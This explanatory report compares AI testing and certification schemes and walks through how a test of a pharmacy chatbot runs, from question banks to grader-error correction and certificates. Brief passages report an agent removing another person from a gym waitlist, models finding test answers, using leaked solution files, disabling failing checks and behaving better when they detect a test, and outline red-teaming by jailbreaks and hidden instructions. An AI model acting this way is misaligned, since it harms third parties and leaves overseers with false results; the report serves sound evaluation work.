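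The AI Verify Foundation accredits testers to help companies identify competent ones. In October 2026 it accredited its first five, AIDX, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, after technical, operational and financial checks. The accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Testers pay no fee. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that the scheme does not certify AI systems as safe, and that an assessment doesn't cover later changes to a system.

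IMDA also keeps adding to the free guidance. Its newest kit, released on the same day as the accreditations, is for AI agents. Testers using it examine both the result and how the agent reached it. Chee reports an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove someone else from the waiting list. A test that only checked whether the user got a place might have counted this as a success.

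### Comparing the services

None of these services certifies AI systems under the arrangements described here, although Shanghai's centre has "certification" in its name and STQC certifies other things. The services differ in who can use them and what they test.

| Service | Who can use it | Who pays | What it tests | What the user gets | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai platform | AI companies across China, with priority for small ones | No price announced | Model answers, labels, AI-generated content and code | Verdict, advice and reports | None announced |
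| NIST AITE | Anyone who accepts the rules, as capacity allows | No fee announced | Performance, so far on image analysis | Scores on a public leaderboard | None, and no endorsement |
| UK and US institutes | Mainly frontier developers, by agreement | Government pays its evaluators | Dangerous capabilities | Findings, sometimes before release | None automatically |
| STQC audit | Companies and government bodies | Customer | Resistance to attack, and configuration | Audit of weaknesses | None stated |
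| Singapore sandbox | Companies with a novel generative AI application | Customer or tester, with possible subsidy | The application, not the underlying model | Private results and a public case study | No regulatory approval |

For a small firm, the Shanghai design looks the most promising on cost. Once a centre has built an automated platform, each further test costs it little, and the firm doesn't need to find a tester or negotiate a contract. Singapore's tools are free, but someone at the firm has to know how to use them and interpret the results. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, quoted on the AI Verify Foundation's sandbox page, considers running the tests the easy part, and deciding which tests to run and what the results mean the hard part. A low price can therefore be misleading if nobody at the firm understands the results. The Shanghai centre's advice on what to fix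 may help if it is specific enough.

Cheap tests also tend to be general. An automated platform can test every chatbot for the same risks, but it is unlikely to check that a particular hospital's chatbot never confuses two drugs with similar names. Singapore's private testers can design a test for that danger, but testing one application can take up to three months of work. It would make sense to test every service automatically and add specialist testing where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. China's framework is similar in that it matches safeguards to the level of risk.

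Some developers do not fit any of these services well. A medium-sized company that sells a language model but no application is too small to be an obvious partner for the British or American institute, and its model is outside the scope of Singapore's sandbox. In China it could use the Shanghai platform, which tests mostly for harmful content, and in India it could use STQC, which tests mostly against attacks.

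The last trade-off arises when one government writes the rules, runs the tests and promotes the industry. This keeps expertise and tools in one place, which helps in a new field with few specialists, but a strict test can embarrass companies the government wants to see grow. In Shanghai, both the internet regulator and the commission responsible for industry guided the testing platform. The city's procurement document also puts help with companies' filing paperwork in the same contract as the safety assessments. A contractor that has coached a company through its application may find it awkward to fail that company's product.

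STQC sells its own tests and also approves and oversees private laboratories that test software, under a procedure set out in STQC (2023). If those laboratories also offer AI audits, STQC will be supervising its competitors. It could be tempted to make their work difficult, though it might equally welcome their help if it has more customers than it can handle.

Singapore separates the jobs better in one respect, because private firms always carry out the sandbox tests. But the AI Verify Foundation writes guidance, publishes tools, introduces customers to testers and accredits the testers, while openly aiming to grow the market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among more than 20 companies consulted on its agent-testing kit. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on its own tools and sandbox, according to Enterprise Singapore's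 *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If other countries adopt it, Singapore's testers will have an early advantage. The standards process would also expose the methods to criticism from experts with no stake in Singapore's industry, a check that a purely national scheme lacks.

NIST's testbed has the clearest division of labour. One group supplies the data, another supplies the models and NIST runs the tests. This works partly because little depends on the results. If developers needed a good score to sell a model, they would have a strong reason to influence which datasets NIST accepts.

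## How does a test run, from application to report?

Suppose a small company applies for a test of a chatbot that answers pharmacy customers' questions about medicines. The testing service has to agree with the company on what to test, choose questions, put them to the chatbot, grade the answers and write a report. No single published procedure covers all these steps, so the service has to combine several.

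The most detailed guide to the middle of the process is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for third-party testers and completed in July 2026. The network links government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The guide covers automated evaluations, in which testers give a model an existing set of questions and software grades its answers. It excludes red-teaming, AI agents, writing new tests, interpreting results, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A test of how often the chatbot gives harmful answers arguably belongs in that last category, but most of the guide's advice still applies to it.

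The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices that NIST released in January 2026. The draft fills one of the gaps because it has a part on analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reported that automated tests work best for tasks that are structured, checkable and stable over time, and less well for subjective ones. For example, software can easily check whether the chatbot gives the right maximum dose of paracetamol, but it has more difficulty checking whether the chatbot spoke kindly enough to a frightened customer.

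### Fixing the version and the claim

Chatbots change often, so the tester first records exactly which one they are testing. The record includes the model's version, the company's standing instructions to it, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It should also name the host whose servers run the model. The International Network warns that the same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts, for example because one has compressed it to save memory.

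The tester and the company also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. GB/T 45654, from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, defines a model's generated content as its raw output, before any other processing. The standard's pass mark therefore applies to the model without its filters, while pharmacy customers see only what gets through them. It would make sense to test both ways, because a company that relies entirely on filters has a problem as soon as someone gets past them, but a test of the bare model can't show what customers will experience. Singapore's AI safety institute has written advice on testing whole systems in realistic conditions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

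The next step is to state the claim to be tested, for example that the chatbot meets this pass mark when it answers customers' questions. The tester should write down the reason for the test, what it measures and what it leaves out. France's evaluation institute, whose advice AISI also summarises, recommends asking which results would change what somebody does next. The pharmacy has little reason to pay for a precise score if it would launch the chatbot whatever the result.

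Researchers in many fields also preregister their studies, which means fixing the methods before they collect data. For an AI test, this includes approving the planned experiments and a draft of the results report before the model arrives. Testers then can't quietly drop the questions that the model got wrong.

### Choosing the questions

A test has construct validity if it measures what the tester claims it measures. A multiple-choice pharmacy exam, for example, measures how much a chatbot knows about medicines. It may be a poor measure of whether customers are safe, because customers don't supply a list of possible answers. If a customer asks about "my heart tablets", a safe answer probably starts by asking which tablets they are. The International Network advises testers to inspect the questions themselves where they can, and to explain how each set of questions relates to the claim. Testers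 should also be wary of choosing a measure because software can easily score it.

If every leading model scores 98 percent on a set of questions, the set has become too easy to show which models are better. A human score on the same questions helps readers judge whether a model's score of, say, 60 percent is impressive or alarming.

If no existing set fits, the tester has to write one. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for this, NIST AI 200-2, which NIST published in August 2026. The method takes organisations through four stages to build tests around their own aims.

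Another advantage of new questions is that the model can't have seen them. Testers call a test contaminated if the model has trained on its questions. Some test authors put a distinctive string of characters in their published files so they can detect this later. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute and published by the country's industry ministry (ISED), recommends keeping some questions private. The tester can then compare the model's scores on the published and private questions. If the chatbot gets 95 percent on the published questions and 80 percent on private ones of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely explanation.

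Withholding a few questions may not be enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate thousands of similar questions and train on those. ISED argues that the risk will fall substantially only if a large proportion is withheld. If testers send the private questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer could also keep a copy. One advantage of running models in a closed environment, as NIST does for AITE, is that it avoids this.

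### The question banks in China's standard

GB/T 45654 gives unusually specific numbers. The standard requires the 90 percent pass mark for content, and the other figures in this table come from its appendix of reference methods. Each bank has to cover every language and content type the service offers.

| What the assessor checks | Size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
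| Answers, graded by people | At least 2,000 | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
| Answers, graded by software | The same bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean |
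| Training data, checked by software | Not applicable | 10% of each type | At least 98% clean |

The provider must update the question banks at least once a month. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting prohibited content and update the list weekly.

A provider cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse everything, because the test also uses a bank of questions that the model should answer. These include questions about China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health. A specialised model can skip topics outside its field, but those topics then go into the bank of questions it should refuse. The pharmacy chatbot could therefore be expected to refuse a question about the Ming dynasty.

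With a single pass mark, a chatbot can pass despite a serious weakness. The main bank must have at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, including political content, violence and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14, including harm to people's physical or mental health. If a bank of 2,000 has only 20 questions on health, the chatbot could give a dangerous answer to every one and lose about one percentage point. For a medicines chatbot, harm to health is close to the main thing a tester should worry about. The tester can add many more health questions than the minimum, and it would be sensible to report the health score separately.

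### Setting the protocol and drawing out the model's ability

The protocol is the full set of procedures for the test, including how to word the prompts and score the answers. The International Network recommends grading every model by the same criteria but allows the prompts to vary. To find out which of two chatbots better handles its customers' wording, the pharmacy should give both the same prompts. Identical prompts can give misleading results when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because one model may misinterpret an instruction that suits the other.

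Capability elicitation means finding settings that bring out a model's ability. The tester might reword an unclear instruction, change the answer format or let the model reason for longer, then see whether the score improves. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, since a model that fails only because of the answer format may wrongly appear harmless. For the pharmacy chatbot, the tester should use the settings that customers will get.

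All this adjustment creates a new problem. After trying thirty prompts, a tester will tend to choose one that happened to suit the questions at hand, and its score on those questions will be too high. The International Network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to split the questions into three sets with no overlap:

- two to five questions for exploring by hand
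- 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings
- 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which the tester doesn't look at until the tuning is over

The number of questions in each set matters more than its share of the bank, so the percentages are only a starting point. With a bank of 2,000, the final set would have 400 to 600 questions, fewer than the 1,000 that GB/T 45654 specifies. A tester who needs to do a lot of tuning for a Chinese assessment should therefore write extra questions for the tuning.

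The protocol also has to set how many times to ask each question, since a model can give different answers to the same words. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 leading models as agents, with each task run five times. It notes that of two agents with the same average score, one may always fail the same tasks, which its developer can then fix or block, while the other fails unpredictably. It also reports that reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025.

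How the tester combines repeated answers depends on the claim being tested. An average suits claims about typical use. For misuse, it may be better to count the test as failed if any attempt gets a forbidden answer, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model gives a forbidden answer 2 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 50 times has a 64 percent chance of getting it at least once.

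### Attacking the model

Testers use red-teaming to find out how the chatbot responds to someone trying to make it misbehave, which ordinary questions don't show. The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025), a Chinese industry standard, describes two versions. In a white-box test, the testers know the model's internal structure and use it to work out which inputs are likely to cause errors. In a black-box test, they see only the inputs and outputs, like most real attackers. For generative models, the standard includes attempts to persuade the model to break its rules and to insert hidden instructions into its input.

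The association's measures include the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that work, and the average number of queries a successful attack needs. Both depend on the attackers as well as the model. A chatbot may resist every attack on an old list but fall to a new one, so the standard also calls for a library of attacks that testers keep up to date. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes another source of new attacks, contests in which participants develop them against models and their defences.

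Testers need to be careful when they combine several measures into one grade, because the overall grade can be higher than any single measure would earn. The Sichuan standard has four grades, from basic to strict. In its worked example, a text model scores 96 points for refusing 96 percent of prohibited requests. It scores 95 for resistance to copying, because a copy that the testers trained on its answers matches it only 5 percent of the time. The average of 95.5 earns the strict grade. But an average of 75 would also earn that grade, although a single measure needs 95. A model that refused 80 percent of prohibited requests and had a copy that matched it 30 percent of the time would average 75 and get the strict grade, even though each result alone would earn the second-lowest grade.

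NIST's ARIA programme combines red-teaming with model testing and field trials, in which people use the system in realistic settings, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. This combination is probably closer to what the pharmacy needs than any one kind of test, but it takes more work. NIST reported in November 2025 that the pilot covered seven applications from five organisations.

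### Running the test and looking for faults

The tester starts with a small run, because a mistake found after 20 questions wastes less work than one found after 2,000. The International Network also recommends using established testing software, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, to reduce the risk of errors in custom code. The tester should keep every prompt and answer, the grader's decisions, and the exact versions of the model and the test code, so that people can later work out why a score changed.

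Someone then has to read many of the answers, especially the failures and the odd ones. A chatbot may have given the right dose in a format that the grader didn't recognise. It may also have cheated. Models have searched for test answers online, found solution files left in the test environment and disabled checks that they were failing. Cutting off internet access prevents some of this, but a chatbot that normally looks things up online is then tested without one of its main tools. Software can search thousands of transcripts for signs of cheating, but testers need to compare a sample of its findings with human judgements.

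A model may also behave better because it has detected the test. If its answers mention being tested, the tester should report that. An answer that doesn't mention the test is weak evidence that the model hasn't detected it, and measuring detection that a model doesn't mention is still an open research problem. More realistic questions may make the test harder to detect. For example, "Is it OK to take ibuprofen with my blood pressure pills?" looks less like a test than a numbered question that lists four drug interactions.

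Some faults come from the equipment. A badly configured server can lower a good model's scores, so the tester should compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences. The tester also needs a rule for counting timeouts. Suppose the chatbot gets 300 questions that it should refuse. It refuses 265, answers 15 and fails to respond to 20 because of a network fault. If the tester counts the timeouts as refusals, the refusal rate is exactly 95 percent and the chatbot passes under GB/T 45654. If the tester leaves them out, as the Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's own standard requires, the rate is 94.6 percent and it fails. It would be better than either to ask the 20 questions again.

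### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Software can check a number against an answer key, but most of the chatbot's answers will be free text. Testers often have another language model grade these, using a rubric that describes what counts as a pass. Even a fairly accurate grader makes some mistakes, and these can change the verdict.

The numbers in this example are an illustration. A chatbot breaks the rules in 8 percent of its answers, and the pass mark is 90 percent clean, so it should pass. The grader is right 95 percent of the time on both good and bad answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 80 are bad and the grader catches 76 of them. The other 920 are clean, but the grader wrongly flags 46. It therefore reports this rate of violations:

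0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.122, or 12.2 percent

The chatbot seems only 87.8 percent clean, so it fails. False alarms outnumber missed violations because there are many more clean answers for the grader to get wrong. With this grader, a chatbot would need a true violation rate below about 5.6 percent to have a reported rate under 10 percent.

If the tester knows how often the grader errs, the correction is simple. Subtract the false alarm rate from the reported rate, then divide by the share of bad answers that the grader catches minus the false alarm rate:

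(0.122 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.072 / 0.90 = 0.08, or 8 percent

The correction needs both error rates, which a single accuracy figure doesn't provide. A grader that passed everything would be 92 percent accurate on this chatbot. So the Shanghai centre's figure of at least 95 percent accuracy isn't enough to correct its platform's results.

To measure the grader's error rates, people have to grade a fairly large sample of the same answers. If the grader were right on 97 percent of clean answers instead of 95, the same reported rate of 12.2 percent would mean a true rate of 10 percent, right at the limit. Estimating the false alarm rate to within two percentage points would take about 460 clean answers graded by people. This also assumes that the human grades are right, although human experts often disagree.

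Another option is for people to recheck only the 122 flagged answers, about an eighth of the total. They would clear the 46 false alarms and leave 76 violations, or 7.6 percent, which is close to the true rate of 8 percent. They would still miss the four bad answers that the grader passed. A lenient grader could pass many more, so they should also check some of the answers that passed.

GB/T 45654 includes no such correction. The chatbot in the example would probably pass the human check but fail the automated one, so it would fail the assessment because of the automated grader.

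### Allowing for chance

Even with perfect grading, the score depends on which questions the tester happened to choose. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of questions the tester could have asked. This suits the pharmacy, which cares about the questions its customers will ask next year, not the particular 1,000 in the test.

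The usual formula for the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of clean answers and n is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions and a score of 90 percent, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many questions. The formula applies only if the questions are independent. Fifty rewordings of one question about aspirin add much less information than fifty different questions.

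GB/T 45654 compares the score with the pass mark and makes no allowance for chance. A model whose true rate is exactly 90 percent would therefore pass a 1,000-question check about half the time. To be confident that the true rate was above 90 percent, a tester would need a score of about 92 percent.

Correcting for the grader's errors widens the margin of error. In the earlier example, the corrected rate of 8 percent has a margin of about 2.3 points, even if the tester knows the grader's error rates exactly. The correction removes the false failure, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.7 to 10.3 percent, so the result doesn't quite prove that the chatbot should pass.

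NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, a more advanced family of statistical models, to results from 22 leading language models on three common tests. In many cases, this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

If the chatbot makes no mistakes, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. Statisticians instead use the "rule of three", which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3/n when there are no failures in n independent questions. The rule works because a chatbot with a failure rate of p gets through n questions without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n.

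A chatbot that answers all 1,000 test questions correctly could thus still have a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent. At 100,000 questions a day, that could mean 300 bad answers daily. A random sample of ordinary questions is therefore a poor way to find rare but deadly mistakes, and the tester should write questions that target them.

### Corrections, repairs and retests

Before the report is final, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors. It may notice that the tester used last month's model, or marked an answer wrong because of an outdated dosage guideline. Neither the International Network nor ISED sets out a procedure for this step. The risk is that the company would also like to soften the conclusions. A reasonable rule would let the company challenge facts in writing, with evidence, within a fixed period. The tester would decide what to change and keep a record of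 each request.

The company then repairs the chatbot and asks for a retest. GB/T 45654 suggests that providers use a bank of test questions to improve their models and test again after each improvement, but it does not require them to keep these questions separate from the assessment questions. If a company trains its chatbot on the questions it got wrong and then repeats the same test, the new score is unreliable because the chatbot has already seen the questions. The retest should use new questions of the same kind and difficulty. It should also repeat some questions from areas where the chatbot did well, since a repair can cause new problems, such as refusing harmless questions about sleeping pills after learning to refuse dangerous ones.

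Repeated attempts also make a chatbot more likely to pass by luck. A chatbot with a true rate of 89 percent has roughly a one in six chance of reaching 90 percent on 1,000 questions. If it takes the test three times, unchanged and with fresh questions each time, its chance of passing at least once is around 40 percent. The report should therefore give the number of attempts and all the scores.

### What the report must disclose and what it may withhold

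ISED recommends that testers be as open as possible by default, and lists what every report should contain at a minimum:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to
- what the tester measured and how
- the model or system, with its version and settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

For the pharmacy chatbot, the method description should cover the languages and age of the questions, the grader's instructions, and how many of the grader's decisions people checked. The tester should also disclose whether the chatbot company is a regular customer.

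To show how uncertain a test score can be, ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so another model that scores 87 percent may not be better. Checking whether intervals overlap is only a rough way to compare models. If both models answered the same questions, a tester can compare their results question by question, which often detects smaller differences.

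Some details are too dangerous to publish. A set of questions about making weapons could help someone make one, and a full account of successful attacks on the chatbot would show others how to repeat them. Testers may also withhold questions to keep them out of training data. ISED suggests that testers instead explain how they wrote and checked the questions and give a few made-up examples.

What to withhold also depends on the reader. The public might learn that 12 percent of attacks on the chatbot succeeded, with a general description of the methods. The developer needs the attacks themselves to fix the weaknesses, and a government body might receive them under secure conditions. The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association wants reports to include prioritised advice on repairs, which is useful to a small company without its own security team. But under its standard, the tester also attaches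 the test data. A developer who receives all the questions can train on them, so the tester should hold back enough questions for the retest.

Deciding whether to publish is hardest for transcripts. Researchers at Princeton University endorse publishing them, and their own work supports doing so. They read full transcripts of AI agents in a simulated customer-service job and found that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, a pattern that the overall accuracy scores didn't reveal. But publishing a transcript also reveals the test question. A tester could publish transcripts for questions it plans to retire and show the rest only to outside reviewers who agree not to share them.

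## What does a certificate add to a test result, and how long does it hold?

The company behind the pharmacy chatbot now has a test report. A hospital that wants to buy the chatbot could judge for itself whether the results are good enough, but few hospitals have anyone who can do that. A certificate gives the hospital a third party's decision, based on the existing measurements. Somebody has to answer for that decision, and the company must meet certain obligations afterwards.

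### From a result to a verdict

If 93 percent of the chatbot's answers were clean, it meets the 90 percent threshold in GB/T 45654. This result is meaningful only because the threshold was set before the certifier saw it. A certifier that chose a threshold afterward could always pick one the chatbot meets.

Someone other than the tester should then decide whether to issue the certificate. A tester who has spent weeks on the chatbot may overlook a gap in their own work, such as too few questions on health. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, requires a separate review for its China mark. According to *Certification Scheme for TÜV Rheinland China Mark* (Chen, 2024), the test report goes to a designated reviewer, and the company issues a certificate only if the reviewer approves. The laboratory may be TÜV Rheinland's own, so the tester and the reviewer may work for the same company.

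The certificate also needs a scope. If it covers version 3.2 of the chatbot answering questions in Mandarin about non-prescription medicines, the hospital can't rely on it for questions about prescriptions. Scope can matter more than the grade. A version of Microsoft Windows once received a fairly high assurance level under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, reports that the evaluation assumed a well-managed community of users with no hostile members. Connecting the computer to the internet therefore put it outside the certificate's scope.

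A test report remains accurate as a record of the test, but a certifier vouches for a product until the certificate expires, so it needs a way to withdraw the certificate early. Under Chen's scheme, TÜV Rheinland suspends or withdraws a certificate if it learns by any means that the product no longer meets the requirements. The holder must then stop using the mark and selling the product as certified, and may have to recall it. A suspension that lasts more than six months becomes a withdrawal.

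Despite these benefits, a certificate gives the hospital less information than the test report. A chatbot that scored 90.1 percent and one that scored 99.9 percent get the same certificate, so a careful buyer should still ask for the report.

### Certifying the company, the product or the agent

Companies have started to get AI certificates. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, the maker of the coding tool Cursor added three certificates in August 2026 to a list that had previously included only a general report on its security controls. One is for information security, and the other two, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, are about AI but certify different things.

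ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's management system, the way it runs its AI work. The organisation has to assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems and control how it handles data. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit, in which auditors first read the documents and then check whether the management system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The cost is hard to know in advance. UL, an American testing company, quotes a price for each job and does not commit to an estimated timetable, according to its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026).

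A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers. It sets rules on conflicts of interest and requires auditors and technical experts to know about AI, according to iTeh Standards' summary, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. The standard appeared in July 2025, after certifiers in the United States, South Korea, India and elsewhere had begun issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026), a report from a working group at Japan's AI Safety Institute. A buyer shown an early certificate has reason to ask whether the certifier has since gained accreditation under the newer standard. In April 2026, the accreditation bodies were still preparing to recognise one another's work on these certificates, so a certificate from abroad may carry less weight.

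An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is good evidence that the pharmacy chatbot's maker has someone in charge of AI risks and a working process for dealing with them. But it is weak evidence that the chatbot recommends the right doses, because a company can follow a sound process and still build a mediocre product. Its advantage is that it goes out of date slowly, since a new model doesn't make the company's procedures obsolete.

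TÜV Rheinland's China mark can certify products as well as management systems. In the version that relies on tests, testers examine the software, the model and the whole system, using data entirely separate from the data that trained and tuned the model. If the product fails some tests, the company has up to six months to fix it and try again, and a second failure ends the application.

The scheme's weak point is its requirements, because it measures the model against "agreed" performance criteria and the product against the product's own specification. Two chatbots with the same mark may therefore have met quite different standards. Chen's long list of reference standards doesn't settle this, because it includes texts such as ISO/IEC 22989, which defines concepts and terms and is unlikely to provide a threshold for passing.

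Product certificates also last three years, but the scheme provides for surveillance only of management systems, which get a one-day check at least every 12 months. Products seem to need these checks more, since a chatbot usually changes faster than its maker's procedures.

AIUC-1 certifies an AI agent as a customer would use it, including its instructions, tools and permissions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched the scheme in 2025. Outside auditors check the controls of the company seeking certification, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews both sets of results and issues the certificate. AIUC described this process in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The British standards body BSI is one of the auditors, according to its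 page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

One of AIUC's examples is an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The auditor looks for settings that limit which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can spend, and for records of each use. Testers then try to make the agent break those limits. The audit and the test together are more informative than either alone, because a limit can exist in the settings and still fail under attack.

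A certified agent must still undergo outside tests at least every three months for harmful answers, invented facts and misuse of tools. The guidance on attacks also recommends red-teaming at least quarterly. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a certified maker of customer-service agents, lists the certificate as valid for 12 months, provided the company keeps up the tests. Getting one typically takes four to ten weeks.

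Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent and tools the certificate covers. Some safeguards are optional, including human review of high-risk answers and a way for people to intervene while the agent is working. A hospital might assume that any certified medical agent has both, when it may have neither.

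Test counts don't help much either. The voice AI company ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. That suggests a serious effort, but a buyer also needs to know how many tests the agents failed, how badly, and what the company did about it.

| Certificate | What a buyer may infer | What a buyer may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a working process for managing AI risks | Any particular product is accurate or safe |
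| TÜV Rheinland China mark, for a tested product | The certified version met the agreed criteria | The current version would pass, or the product is as good as another with the mark |
| AIUC-1 | The agent in scope has certain controls, and testers regularly attack it | The vendor's other agents are similar, or the agent has every optional safeguard |

AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. This gives AIUC an incentive to be strict, though its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear.

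### Is the science good enough?

In 2024 the British AI Security Institute judged the science of evaluation "too nascent" to provide confident assurances that a particular system is safe. It said one difficulty was that testers could not tell how close they had come to the limit of a model's abilities. Users can add tools or train a model further, and someone with a strong motive may get more out of it than the testers did. A test that finds no dangerous ability therefore does not prove that the model lacks one. The institute still considered independent tests useful for checking companies' claims and helping developers improve their safeguards.

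Testing methods have changed a lot since then, but this difficulty remains for any open-ended claim of safety. It matters much less for a certificate that covers something specific. For example, a tester can establish fairly well that a chatbot refused at least 95 percent of 300 listed questions, whatever else it may be able to do.

The people building certification schemes mostly accept that certification has limits. AIUC states that neither certification nor broader assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. Japan AISI's working group, which includes accreditation bodies, certifiers and standards specialists, doubts that traditional certification suits AI at all. Certifiers have usually assessed organisations, products and people separately, and at one point in time. An AI service keeps changing and often depends on several companies, so the group thinks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate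 alone can't show that a company has its AI under control.

The group looked for a replacement for this approach by studying cases in which a person and an AI system work as a team, such as a restaurant manager supervising a serving robot. Testing the robot is only part of the assessment, because the manager has to understand its limits and a customer may step into its path. The group listed six things an assessor could examine: the service, the machine, the person, the team, the organisation behind them, and the interaction between person and machine.

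Its provisional answer was to focus on the service that reaches the customer. An assessor would combine an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of the organisation with an assessment of the machine and some check on the person. Members had milder versions of the British institute's doubts. They disagreed about how much of the list needs separate assessment, and some questioned whether formal certification was right for the person. They also found it hard to define an "appropriate" answer or to compare services that produce very different things.

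The group wants assessment to continue throughout a service's life, and may propose grades, which would give more information than a pass or fail. It has not settled who would own such a scheme, and it plans to involve more certifiers and the companies they would assess. ISO/IEC 42007, an international framework for assessing AI systems, was still in development in April 2026, and the group doubted that assessors would use it directly.

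Another answer is to assess a system in parts. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source technology, announced the Appia Foundation, which will write public specifications for assessing AI. The specifications will have two layers, one with requirements and guidance and one to help assessors check them. Each company would assess the part it is responsible for and pass the evidence on to its customers. The pharmacy chatbot's maker could then reuse the model developer's evidence and pay only for tests of its own instructions, filters and medical data. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives reusable evidence from third-party checks as a reason for helping to found Appia.

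This could save small firms a lot of money, but it works less well for problems that arise when the parts are combined. A developer may show that its model reliably follows instructions, and the chatbot's maker may show that its instructions are medically correct, yet the model may still misread one of them, so somebody has to test the finished chatbot. AIUC similarly argues that tests of the underlying model can't establish whether a company has configured its own agent properly.

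Appia's first members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers will help write criteria for their own products. Among the other members, Mastercard wants evidence that AI systems meet expectations, and Armilla AI sees shared criteria as a way for insurers to price AI risk. How demanding the criteria are will depend partly on whose interests prevail.

### When a certificate attracts the wrong applicants

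Buyers may also read a narrow certificate too broadly. In Zorz's (2026) interview, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University agreed that "certified" sounds like a verdict on the whole product. A Common Criteria certificate actually means that a laboratory checked one version, in one configuration, against claims the vendor had written down.

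An unknown firm with a bad product may gain a lot from this misunderstanding, while a well-known firm with a good product gains little from another certificate. If both can get the certificate equally easily, the unknown firm has more reason to apply.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, by the economist Benjamin Edelman, compared websites with and without trust seals in the mid-2000s, using safety ratings from a company that tested sites for problems such as spyware and spam. About 5.4 percent of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify that applicants deserved trust. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than others.

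Edelman's figures show that a buyer who treated a TRUSTe seal as a good sign would have been wrong on average, although most sites with the seal were fine and the figures don't show that getting it made any site worse. So a requirement for AI certification has to be harder for a bad product to meet than for a good one. Requiring a company to have a written policy on harmful answers probably doesn't achieve this, because any company can write one. An unannounced test with new attack prompts is better at separating good products from bad ones.

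### Flaws that appear after the certificate

Even a strict certifier can only assess a product as it is at the time. The best data on what happens later come from Common Criteria, which has been running since about 2000. Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 5,356 certificates, 1,631 of them active, and wrote software to match the certified products with a public American database of security flaws. In a sample they checked by hand, 89 percent of the product matches were correct.

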